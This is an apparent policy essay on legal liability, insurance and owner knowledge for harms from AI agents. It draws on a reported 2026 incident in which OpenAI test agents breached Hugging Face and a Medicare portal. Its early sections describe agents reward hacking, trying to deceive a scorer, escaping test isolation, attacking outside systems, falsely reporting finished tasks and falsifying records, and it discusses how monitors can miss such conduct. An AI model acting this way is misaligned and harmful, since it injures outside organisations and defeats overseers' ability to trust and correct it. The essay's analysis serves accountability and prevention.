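Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight makes the danger look more obvious than it was. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June knew agents were breaking the rules, but not of any harm outside OpenAI. By 5 July, however, people at the company had seen enough to expect the agents to try to get out again. OpenAI is the only source for most of these dates, because METR's agreement with the company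 did not cover how well OpenAI had detected or handled the attack.

OpenAI took much longer to notice another breach. On 18 June, an agent told to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of old runs. On 10 September the company emailed the public tip-off address of the responsible agency, Services Australia. Staff found the email the next day, and the Prime Minister's office did not hear about it for nine days.

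OpenAI was therefore unaware of the breach for up to eight weeks, and then took another four weeks to tell Australia. Only the first delay is evidence that owners struggle to know what their systems do. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said the second occurred because OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts. He admitted to a parliamentary inquiry that the response was "not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

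Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests that dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The public may therefore have learned of the earliest breach about three months after it happened, but we can't infer from this when Anthropic found out.

### Foreseeing what an agent may do

OpenAI could foresee that its agents might cheat. Developers have known for years about *reward hacking*, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score, and OpenAI published research on it a decade ago. But it would have been very hard to foresee why the cheating led to an attack on another company.

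ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. METR found that agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers. They could have got full marks by submitting these, but they reasoned that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They spent days trying to deceive this scorer, though OpenAI had not set up any such check. METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this attempt.

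No reasonable tester would have predicted all of that, but a tester could have asked whether the tasks were solvable. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of all the tasks, but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them might have prevented the attack, even if nobody had known what the agents would otherwise do.

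Testing one agent on its own reveals little about what 1,200 of them will do together, just as the refrigeration firm learned little about several hundred warehouses by testing one. The agents shared discoveries, assigned each other work, and sometimes risked failing their own task by running experiments to help the others.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study partly funded by Microsoft, gives a more general reason for such surprises. The user sets an agent's goal, but the agent chooses the means and can change them as it works. A refrigeration firm would need only a timer if it already knew the cheapest way to run its compressors, so it cannot have the benefits of an agent without accepting some surprises.

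Reed and colleagues also explain how knowledge is divided along the supply chain. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models. Deployers adapt the models to particular uses, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Users know what they want the system to do, but they may never hear about weaknesses that a supplier found and kept confidential. In the blackout case, the developer might know that its model tends to act on many devices at once, while the refrigeration firm knows that compressors draw a surge of power when they start. The blackout would then be foreseeable only if the two companies combined what they know. This part of the problem is commercial, and a contract requiring the developer to disclose what it knows could solve much of it.

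### Supervising agents while they run

Reading all 70,000 messages and files on the message board, at 30 seconds each, would have taken one person about 583 hours, or nearly fifteen weeks of full-time work. The agents posted them in about five days, so OpenAI would have needed five people reading around the clock to keep up. That means about fifteen staff working in shifts, which OpenAI could easily have afforded.

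But 30 seconds is far too short. The first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", and METR found that such messages were hard to interpret without a lot of context. To get that context, a reader would need the agents' transcripts, which record their reasoning and actions. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). At only one million tokens each, they would total nearly a billion words and take one person more than thirty years to read full-time. METR also had the advantage of knowing which agents had used the board. Nobody knew in advance which of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched would matter.

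Like OpenAI, Anthropic works at this scale. It has reported about 30,000 agents running at once, so looking at each for 30 seconds would take 250 hours.

Most supervisors would therefore rely on summaries, perhaps written by the agents themselves. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is risky. In the study, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents fail. The agents had email accounts, file storage and wide control over their own virtual computers. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. One agent, trying to protect a secret, disabled its own email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the study does not measure how common they are, but it does show that a supervisor sometimes has to check the email account itself instead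 of the agent's report. Shapira and colleagues also judge that their agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them, which is a problem for any company that expects its agents to ask for help.

Software can do much of the watching instead. OpenAI now uses automated monitors that examine its agents' reasoning and actions, and it says they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, the attack doesn't show that supervising thousands of agents is impossible. But OpenAI made this claim about an attack it already understood, and its monitors may do worse against a new kind of attack. They also depend partly on what the agents write about their own reasoning. Reed and colleagues cite research that found a model's explanation of a decision may have no connection with how the model reached it. OpenAI's agents described their attempts at deception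 quite openly, but later models might not.

People still have to deal with the alerts. Suppose a monitor checks 30,000 agents once a day and wrongly flags one in a hundred, which produces 300 false alarms a day. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If each false alarm took that long, the company would need about nineteen people a day to dismiss them. Those people would also have to stay alert while knowing that almost every alarm was false.

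The alert of 27 June shows that detection alone is not enough. The monitoring tool worked, and people investigated and found the message board, but they judged that the test could go on. Better software might have given them more information, but somebody at OpenAI also needed the authority and a good enough reason to stop an experiment the company wanted to finish.

### Reconstructing what happened

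An owner that can't watch its agents may still be able to examine the records afterwards. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI and delegated most of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much to read. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were also hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

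METR's assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch the assistants lying, but could not rule it out. It also estimated that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsified records of what an agent had done. But OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate such records affected the logs its monitors see. The two organisations may have been talking about different records.

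They also disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the solutions to their exercises, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. This matters for prevention because hiding the solutions more carefully might not stop an agent that is trying to study the scorer. If two teams with such good access could not agree after several weeks, a refrigeration firm using another company's model might never find out why its agent did something.

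METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, the two things a company would most want to know to prevent another attack. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such questions could take weeks or months.

Finding out which other organisations its agents have harmed is also expensive for OpenAI. Its review goes back to November 2025 and covers about 50 petabytes of data. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company has told over 100 organisations about incidents and is spending more than $500,000 a day on the review. At that rate, the refrigeration firm would use up its assets in forty days, though it would have far less data to search.

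Kwon agreed with the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it. This weakens liability as a deterrent, because victims cannot sue over a harm they don't know about, and the company that caused it may be the only one able to tell them. A blackout or an epidemic would be obvious, but its victims might still be unable to trace it to a particular AI system.

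### Is this any different from employing people?

Large firms already answer for thousands of employees whom nobody can watch all day. They choose employees carefully, limit what each may do, and audit the results. A bank, for example, can limit the cash in each till without knowing which cashier will steal.

Most of these methods also work for agents, and some work better. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single model. A company can test a few copies to learn about the rest, which no employer can do with people. It can also shut all of them down at once.

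But copies share the same weaknesses, and they may not report each other. If 700 employees were planning a burglary, one of them would probably tell a manager or let it slip to someone else. METR found agents that joined the attack even though they had acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Employees also risk prison or losing their jobs, but it isn't clear that either threat would deter an agent.

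Limiting what agents can do, as the cap on compressor starts does, is more promising than trying to predict their behaviour, because limits can work whatever the agent is trying to do. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents attacked systems outside their task less than one per cent as often when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its coding customers. If that result holds up, ordinary customers face much less danger than the July attack suggests, and OpenAI's testers knowingly took much of the risk. They removed safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but this made them much more dependent on the test environment's isolation, which failed.

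OpenAI also chose to launch tens of thousands of agents at once. A school that takes more children on a trip than its teachers can watch can't excuse an accident by saying that it had too few teachers. Similarly, a company that chooses to run more agents than it can supervise may be negligent in not knowing what they do. Ignorance is a better excuse when the company had adequate monitoring and the agent did something that no reasonable monitor would have caught.

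### When does a company count as knowing something?

Many legal rules depend on what a company knew. Under American agency law, a company generally counts as knowing what its employees know about matters within their jobs, even if they never tell their managers. No court has ruled on the Hugging Face attack, but in a civil case a court would probably find that OpenAI knew about the message board from 27 June, whatever its leaders had realised, because the responders who found it that day were doing their job.

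Some courts also combine what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank did not file the required reports. An appeals court held that the jury could add together what various employees knew, because dividing work among employees also divides the company's knowledge among them. Other American courts have refused to do this in fraud cases, where it could make a company guilty even if each employee was innocent.

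For many crimes, English law traditionally attributes fault to a company only through the people who direct it. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a shop manager was too junior for his fault to count as the company's. But in *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), the Privy Council said that whose actions and knowledge count as the company's depends on the purpose of the rule. Meridian's investment managers had secretly bought a large stake in another company, which Meridian had to disclose as soon as it knew about it. The judges counted the managers' knowledge as Meridian's, because otherwise the directors would have had a reason to pay as little attention as possible. The same reasoning would suit a law requiring AI companies to report breaches.

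None of these rules treats information inside an AI system as something the company knows. In a related case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the Singapore Court of Appeal decided whether one side had known of the other's mistake by asking what the programmer had known. So even if an agent wrote plainly in its transcript that it was about to break into a server, the company would not legally know this until somebody read the transcript.

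A company can also be liable for what it *should* have known, as in negligence, and many statutes treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge. American courts have let shareholders sue directors who made no serious effort to stay informed. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Managers had received positive tests for listeria, but the complaint alleged that the board had no system for receiving reports on food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Such lawsuits compensate the company rather than the people who were poisoned, but they give directors a reason to make sure bad news reaches them.

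These rules prevent a company from escaping liability by keeping its leaders uninformed, but they don't let a court treat the company as knowing something that nobody there had worked out. One engineer at the refrigeration firm may have known that compressors draw a surge of power when they start, while another knew that the agent waited for cheap electricity. A court could attribute both facts to the firm, but the family would still have to argue that somebody should have connected them.

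### Why strict liability still depends on knowledge

Strict liability avoids these disputes because the refrigeration firm could owe damages regardless of what anyone knew. But the threat of damages makes the firm more careful only if it can find out which precautions work.

Take again the device that staggers the restarts, which costs $50,000 a year and lowers expected damages by $270,000. Suppose the firm could pay for a blackout in full, but its engineers don't know what might go wrong. They suggest ten devices at $50,000 each, only one of which would prevent the blackout, and they can't tell which. Buying all ten would cost $500,000 to save $270,000. Buying one at random would cost $50,000 for a one-in-ten chance of saving $270,000, which is worth only $27,000. The firm would buy nothing, even though it is liable for the entire loss.

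If the engineers could narrow the list to five devices, the firm would buy all five for $250,000. Identifying the right device would be worth $220,000 a year to the firm, because it would save $270,000 and pay $50,000. But an investigation with only a one-in-ten chance of succeeding would be worth $22,000 a year, and the firm would not begin one that it expected to cost more.

Without any device, the firm can still use the agent less, or not at all. A blackout with an annual probability of one in 1,000 costs $300,000 a year on average, so the firm should switch the agent off unless the agent saves more than that. To make this decision, the firm has to estimate how likely a blackout is, but it doesn't have to know how one would happen. If it thinks the probability is one in 100,000, it will expect to pay only $3,000 a year and will keep the agent running.

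Such estimates take a long time to get from experience. As a rough statistical rule, someone who has seen no accident in *n* trials can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk per trial is below 3/*n*. After 300 quiet evenings, the firm can rule out only a risk above one in 100 per evening. To rule out an annual risk above one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 years without a blackout. Three hundred similar firms could collect that experience in ten years if they shared their records, but by then they would almost certainly be using different models.

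Mistakes in these estimates may not cancel out. If a hundred firms each guess how dangerous an agent is, those that guess too low will tend to use it, and those that guess too high will tend not to. The firms using it would then disproportionately be ones that underestimate the risk. Strict liability would make these firms pay after an accident, but it wouldn't correct their guesses beforehand.

A firm can use a system less without understanding it. By 25 July, OpenAI had switched off ExploitGym and stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack, although investigators were still working out what it had done. This was sensible, but it came after the attack. Before the attack, OpenAI had seen its agents message each other, reach the internet and take over an internal service, and strict liability would have given it a stronger reason to act on those signs. If a catastrophe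 came without such signs, strict liability could help prevent it only by making companies run fewer agents.

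## Can an owner pay for a catastrophe?

The refrigeration firm cannot pay for the blackout, so it has less reason to prevent one, even if its engineers know which device would do so. A company that could pay the whole $300 million would save $270,000 a year in expected damages by installing the $50,000 device that staggers the restarts. The refrigeration firm has only $20 million to lose, a fifteenth as much, so the device would save it only $18,000 a year, and it won't buy it. It would need about $56 million in assets before the device was worth buying.

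### The judgment-proof model

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, set out the general form of this calculation. Let *x* be what an owner spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the size of the harm. The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

*x + p(x)h*

The best level of care minimizes this sum. Spending on care should rise until one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected harm.

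Under strict liability, an owner with assets *w* pays for the whole harm if it can, and otherwise pays everything it has. It therefore minimises

*x + p(x) · min(h, w)*

where min(*h*, *w*) is the smaller of the two amounts. If the owner's assets are at least as large as the harm, the two sums are the same, and the owner takes the best level of care for selfish reasons. If its assets are smaller, it stops spending too soon. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000, who will treat an accident that costs $100,000 exactly like one that costs $30,000.

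Suppose an AI company has $50 billion in assets, and its system has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm. A safety programme that costs $1 billion a year would halve that risk. The programme is worth having because it would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so the programme reduces the company's own expected losses by only $0.25 billion a year, and it declines. The programme would pay for itself only if the company had at least $200 billion in assets. If the disaster happens, the company's $50 billion would cover at most a tenth of the victims' losses.

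The company may also run a system that it ought to switch off. Even with the programme, this system costs society $3.5 billion a year in programme spending and remaining expected harm. Without the programme, the company's expected payment is $0.5 billion a year. If the system earns $1 billion a year, the company will run it without the programme and make a profit.

Shavell found that a negligence rule gives such owners a stronger reason to take care. Suppose courts would regard the programme as reasonable care. Under strict liability, buying it halves the chance that the company has to pay. Under negligence, buying it removes the liability, so it saves the company on average 1 per cent of its assets a year instead of half of 1 per cent. The company would then buy the programme once its assets reached $100 billion. But if the disaster happened anyway, the victims would get nothing, because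 the company had taken reasonable care.

For simplicity, Shavell treated care as effort that costs no money. The economist Randolph Beard showed in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) that paying for care can change the result, because victims can't collect money that an owner has already spent on precautions. If an accident would take everything the owner has, the victims in effect bear part of the cost of the precautions. The owner may then take more care than Shavell's model predicts, or even too much.

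Suppose a firm with $10 million has an 80 per cent chance of causing $12 million in harm, and $4 million of precautions would reduce the chance to 50 per cent. The precautions prevent only $3.6 million of expected harm, so they aren't worth their cost. But the firm buys them anyway, because it expects to lose $8 million without them and $7 million with them, which is the $4 million it spends plus half of the remaining $6 million.

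*On the Judgment Proof Problem* concludes that when care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence, the reverse of Shavell's ranking. This difference matters much less for rare disasters. In the $500 billion example, the AI company's $1 billion of spending reduces what victims could collect by $1 billion, but the chance that they would be collecting is only 0.5 per cent, so the reduction is worth $5 million a year to the company. The company would still refuse the programme, and it would still need about twice as much money to accept the programme under strict liability as under negligence.

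### Limited liability and bankruptcy

A company's assets limit what victims can collect because its shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose what they paid for their shares but don't normally owe the company's debts. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. If a catastrophe bankrupted the company, the co-founders' investments might become worthless, but controlling the company would not by itself make them liable for the rest of the damage.

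A company can lower the limit further by moving a dangerous activity into a subsidiary that owns very little. Shavell noted that American states typically required no minimum capital to form a company. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi had run over a pedestrian, who alleged that Carlton ran his taxis through ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. New York's highest court would not let the pedestrian claim against Carlton personally on those facts alone. Judges can disregard limited liability, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but they usually require fraud or an owner who treated the company's money as his own.

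Courts sometimes block more obvious attempts to avoid liability. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson, which faced tens of thousands of claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer, transferred the claims to a new subsidiary and put it into bankruptcy two days later. A federal appeals court dismissed the bankruptcy in 2023 because Johnson & Johnson had promised the subsidiary up to about $61.5 billion, so it was not in financial distress. This reasoning offers claimants little protection when a subsidiary had little money from the start.

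An AI developer may not even need a subsidiary. When it sells a model to the refrigeration firm, that firm runs the dangerous system and has only $20 million. Victims can collect more only if the law also makes the developer liable.

When a company fails, the people it injured have to share its assets with its other creditors. In an American bankruptcy, lenders who hold collateral are paid first, up to its value, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and certain wages and taxes. Injured people generally rank alongside suppliers and ordinary bondholders, and this group divides what remains in proportion to their claims. Shareholders receive anything left over.

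Suppose the AI company with $50 billion in assets owes $20 billion to lenders with collateral and $10 billion to ordinary bondholders. After a $500 billion disaster, the secured lenders take their $20 billion, which leaves $30 billion to meet claims of $510 billion. The victims recover about 6 per cent of their losses, instead of the 10 per cent they would recover if the company had no debt. Debt also weakens the company's reason to be careful. Its shareholders have only $20 billion to lose, so the $1 billion safety programme saves them just $0.1 billion a year.

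This ranking seems unfair to the victims. A bank can inspect the company, demand collateral and charge more interest if the business looks dangerous, while the man who died in the blackout never agreed to take any risk on the refrigeration firm. Legislators could put injured people ahead of banks, which would give banks a reason to check how safely a borrower operates. But banks would also charge more for loans, leaving the borrower with less money to lose.

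### What one AI company has

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, and that a private sale of shares to Nvidia, Microsoft and four other companies raised $26 billion. Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion from the public sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together, these sums total about $237 billion, excluding anything the company has earned or spent since September.

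That would be enough to pay for Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage by an estimate Friedman cites, but it is only 1.5 per cent of his $16 trillion figure for the coronavirus pandemic. A much smaller disaster than the pandemic could still exceed Anthropic's resources. In 2024 the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $13.7 million. At that rate, an attack that killed 20,000 people would do $274 billion of harm, although courts often award less for a death.

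Anthropic also needs money for the purchases and leases it has committed to, which total about $895.4 billion and are almost all for computing. It must pay $69.8 billion of this within twelve months, which would reduce the $237 billion to about $167 billion. In the $500 billion example, the safety programme would be worth buying for an owner with $237 billion but not for one with $167 billion.

The subtraction makes Anthropic look poorer than it is because it leaves out the company's income. Revenue in the third quarter was nearly $17 billion. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for that quarter, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* notes that this included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

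However, that income could fall quickly if customers left after a disaster. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of Anthropic's costs are fixed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes reporting that Anthropic must pay for most of its cloud computing contracts whether or not it uses them.

In a bankruptcy, the suppliers could then claim alongside the victims. Suppose that Anthropic had $237 billion, that its suppliers had lost $300 billion even after reselling the computing capacity, and that its victims had lost $500 billion. The victims would receive about 30 per cent of their losses, compared with 47 per cent without the suppliers' claims. Insurance might add to that, but National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that the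 whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

### Why market value is misleading

A company cannot spend its market value, which is the price of a share multiplied by the number of shares. Anthropic's was about $2 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, equal to the cost of four $500 billion disasters. The share price depends on the profits that investors expect in future. Anthropic could raise money by selling new shares, but it would have to sell them after the disaster, when investors might expect much smaller profits.

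Suppose a disaster reduced the value of the whole business, including its cash, by 80 per cent to $400 billion, and the company owed the victims $500 billion. It could not raise the missing $100 billion by selling new shares. After the sale, the company would have $500 billion in assets and $500 billion in debts, so the shares would be worth nothing.

Such a fall is plausible because the disaster would show that the company's main product was dangerous. Customers might stop using it, and governments might order the company to withdraw it. A disaster at one company could also harm the others. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any leading AI system could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Rivals that might otherwise have bought the failed company could be losing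 money too.

Market value matters for deterrence even if victims cannot collect it. Shareholders have a strong reason to avoid a disaster that would wipe out their $2 trillion in shares. Halving a 1 per cent annual risk of that loss would save them an expected $10 billion a year, so they should be eager to spend $1 billion on the safety programme. This is a serious objection to applying Shavell's model to a company's cash alone.

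The objection is weaker if the company's value depends on staying ahead of its competitors. Shareholders may fear that a delay for safety testing would cost them more than a small risk of disaster. If a rival's disaster would also destroy much of the company's value, the company's own precautions protect less of that value. A high share price can also fall for ordinary reasons. Shareholders of a company about to default on its computing contracts have little left to lose, and they might welcome a gamble that could save it.

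### Four companies after a disaster

Several large companies have already had to pay for accidents that threatened their survival.

| Company | What happened | Cost | What the company had before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | A software error caused unwanted share trades in 2012 | Over $460 million | About $365 million in cash |
| BP | The Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 | About $65 billion, as BP estimated in 2018 | A profit of $16.6 billion in 2009 |
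| PG&E | Californian wildfires, mainly in 2017 and 2018 | $25.5 billion in settlements | A market value of about $25 billion before the worst fire |
| TEPCO | The Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 | ¥23.4 trillion, as the Japanese government estimated in 2023 | Net assets of about ¥2.5 trillion in 2010 |

The failure at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, is the closest of these cases to an AI accident. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. Before the market opened, an automated system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. When it opened, old software on that server began sending orders without stopping, and Knight traded about 397 million shares in 45 minutes.

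Knight's share price fell by about 75 per cent in two days. Investors rescued the company with $400 million in exchange for roughly 70 per cent of it. Knight paid the people it had traded with what it owed them, so its shareholders bore most of the loss. The rescue shows how expensive it is to raise money after a disaster, even when nobody was injured and investors still believe in the business.

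BP managed to pay for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, although its shares lost more than half their value in about ten weeks. It suspended its dividend, sold tens of billions of dollars' worth of assets and agreed with governments to spread some payments over up to eighteen years. It could do this because its other oil fields were still making money. An AI company that sells the same model to all its customers might have no comparable business unaffected by the disaster. BP also agreed not to rely on an American law that would have limited its liability for economic and environmental damages to $75 million, unless it had been grossly negligent or had broken certain federal rules.

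PG&E, a Californian electricity company, was less able to pay. California makes utilities pay for property damage from fires their equipment starts, even if they were careful, so PG&E was already subject to something like strict liability. Even so, in 2018 a worn hook on a power line almost a century old broke and started a fire that destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

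PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, expecting more than $30 billion in wildfire claims. Its settlement promised individual victims $13.5 billion, but half of this was in PG&E shares, so their compensation depended partly on the success of the company that had burned down their homes. By 2024 the trust handling their claims had paid about 70 per cent of the amounts it had approved, whereas the bankruptcy plan paid ordinary suppliers in full, in cash.

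TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, comes closest to the $500 billion example. Japanese law made it liable without proof of fault and without limit, but required only ¥120 billion of financial cover for the plant. Its net assets before the accident were about a tenth of the eventual cost. The Japanese state took control of TEPCO in 2012 and has advanced most of the money for compensation.

In 2022, after some of TEPCO's shareholders sued its former managers, a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, or about $95 billion. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2025 because it found that they could not have foreseen such a large tsunami. The case showed both weaknesses of relying on owners, since the defendants could not have paid that much and were eventually found not liable.

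### How much can a limited owner do?

These disasters are exceptional, and the largest AI companies can pay for most harms. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance did not cover the whole amount. Without any insurance, the settlement would have cost Anthropic about 1 per cent of the cash and investments it held in September. Those holdings would have covered the $300 million blackout more than 400 times.

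Older technology companies have much larger profits. Alphabet, which owns Google, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, so it could have paid for the damage from Hurricane Katrina with about fifteen months of profit. These companies could also easily pay for some disasters that legislators call catastrophic. California's law on frontier AI, for example, counts a single incident as catastrophic if it does more than $1 billion of property damage. For harms of this size, whether victims get their money probably depends mainly on whether the law makes a large company liable.

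Even an owner that cannot pay in full has some reason to be careful. In Shavell's model, an owner with very few assets takes no care, but above a certain level of assets, care rises with assets. An owner that could pay a tenth of the harm will buy any precaution that prevents at least ten dollars of expected harm for each dollar it costs. Many of the best precautions, such as the limit on how many compressors can start in a minute, may be that cheap.

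Suppose the AI company with $50 billion could choose from a series of precautions instead of the single $1 billion programme. Each costs $100 million a year and halves the remaining risk of a $500 billion disaster.

| Precautions bought | Remaining annual risk | Saving to society from the latest one | Saving to the company from the latest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | $2,500 million | $250 million |
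| 2 | 0.25% | $1,250 million | $125 million |
| 3 | 0.125% | $625 million | $62.5 million |
| 4 | 0.063% | $313 million | $31 million |
| 5 | 0.031% | $156 million | $16 million |
| 6 | 0.016% | $78 million | $8 million |

Society would be best off if the company bought five precautions. The company buys only two, because the third would cost it $100 million and save it $62.5 million. Those two still remove three-quarters of the original risk, even though the company could pay only a tenth of the damage. So an owner's inability to pay for most of a catastrophe doesn't show that liability will do little to prevent it.

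The remaining risk is still eight times what it should be. Liability could prevent most of the danger or hardly any of it, depending on what the company must give up to reduce the risk. If cheap engineering can halve the risk, the threat of losing $50 billion may be enough to make the company do it. If halving the risk means delaying a model by a year while competitors release theirs, the company will probably take the risk.

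### Harms that no payment could repair

Damages require someone to claim them and a court to order them, and neither would exist if an AI system killed everyone. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing mentions the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". thezvi observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if everyone died.

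This changes the last part of Shavell's formula. The owner's payment grows with the harm until it equals the owner's assets, stays at that level for larger harms, and falls to zero for a disaster that destroys the courts. An owner who cared only about paying damages would therefore spend more to avoid bankruptcy than to avoid human extinction.

Real owners also want to stay alive, and they care about their families and other people, but concern for their own safety may not make them careful enough. Mountaineers accept a real chance of death to make a climb, and the head of an AI company might accept a small chance of dying in return for great wealth or a cure for cancer. The other eight billion people would face the same risk without agreeing to it, and they could not make the company pay for imposing it.

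Liability can still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly. An AI company that restricts its agents' access to other computers to avoid ordinary lawsuits may also make it harder for a future system to escape human control. But some precautions, such as an expensive test of whether a model is hiding an ability to seize power, might help only in the worst case. The company would save nothing in damages by running such a test if the only disaster it could prevent is one that no court would survive.

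## How much of the loss can insurance cover?

A company with liability insurance pays a premium each year, and the insurer pays the damages the company owes to other people, up to a limit. The company normally pays the first part of any claim itself, called the deductible. If the refrigeration firm had a policy with a $300 million limit, the victims of the blackout could collect everything it owed them, even though it has only $20 million of its own.

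Such a policy need not be very expensive. A $300 million blackout with an annual probability of one in 1,000 costs an insurer $300,000 a year on average, so the insurer might charge $400,000 to cover its expenses and make a profit. But the firm has little reason to buy the policy. It can lose only its $20 million, and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing that costs it $20,000 a year on average. Nearly all the benefit would go to the victims, which is one reason some reformers want to make insurance compulsory.

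### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer can sell cover at a reasonable price if its customers' losses are largely independent, if it can estimate how often they will happen and how much they will cost, and if it has enough capital to survive a bad year. Car insurance meets these conditions well. Drivers mostly crash on different days for different reasons, insurers have records of millions of crashes, and no single crash threatens a large insurer.

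Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms that run AI agents, and each firm has a 1 per cent chance each year of a $10 million claim. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the firms' accidents are independent, the total will usually be close to that, and claims will exceed $200 million in fewer than one year out of 500.

Now suppose that all 1,000 firms use the same model, and the only danger is a single fault that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident at every firm at once. Each firm's risk is the same as before, and so is the insurer's average cost. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $10 billion. If it saved $100 million a year, it would take a century to save that much, and the fault might appear in the first year. Signing up more firms would only increase the amount owed when the fault appears, because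 adding firms makes total losses more predictable only when the losses are independent.

A shared fault can bankrupt an insurer even if it is unlikely. If the fault has an annual probability of one in 1,000, it accounts for only a tenth of each firm's risk. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. An insurer could meet that requirement with about $200 million, but this would cover only 2 per cent of the claims if the fault appeared.

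Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. He worries about a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. On this view, insurers could cover the blackout but might not be able to cover the same fault at every firm that uses the model.

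RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI losses could accumulate across different kinds of insurance. According to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026), they include attacks that exploit the same weakness in many systems and dependence on a common model or cloud provider. Another is a legal shock, which doesn't require an accident. If a court decided that a popular hiring program discriminated against older applicants, every employer that had used it might face claims over past decisions.

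Insurers do cover some correlated losses. A hurricane damages thousands of houses at once, but insurers pass part of the risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers. A reinsurer can balance hurricanes in Florida against earthquakes in Japan, because one doesn't cause the other. But companies in Florida and Japan may use the same AI model, so spreading the risk across countries gives less protection. Spreading it across models would help more if their developers don't make the same mistakes.

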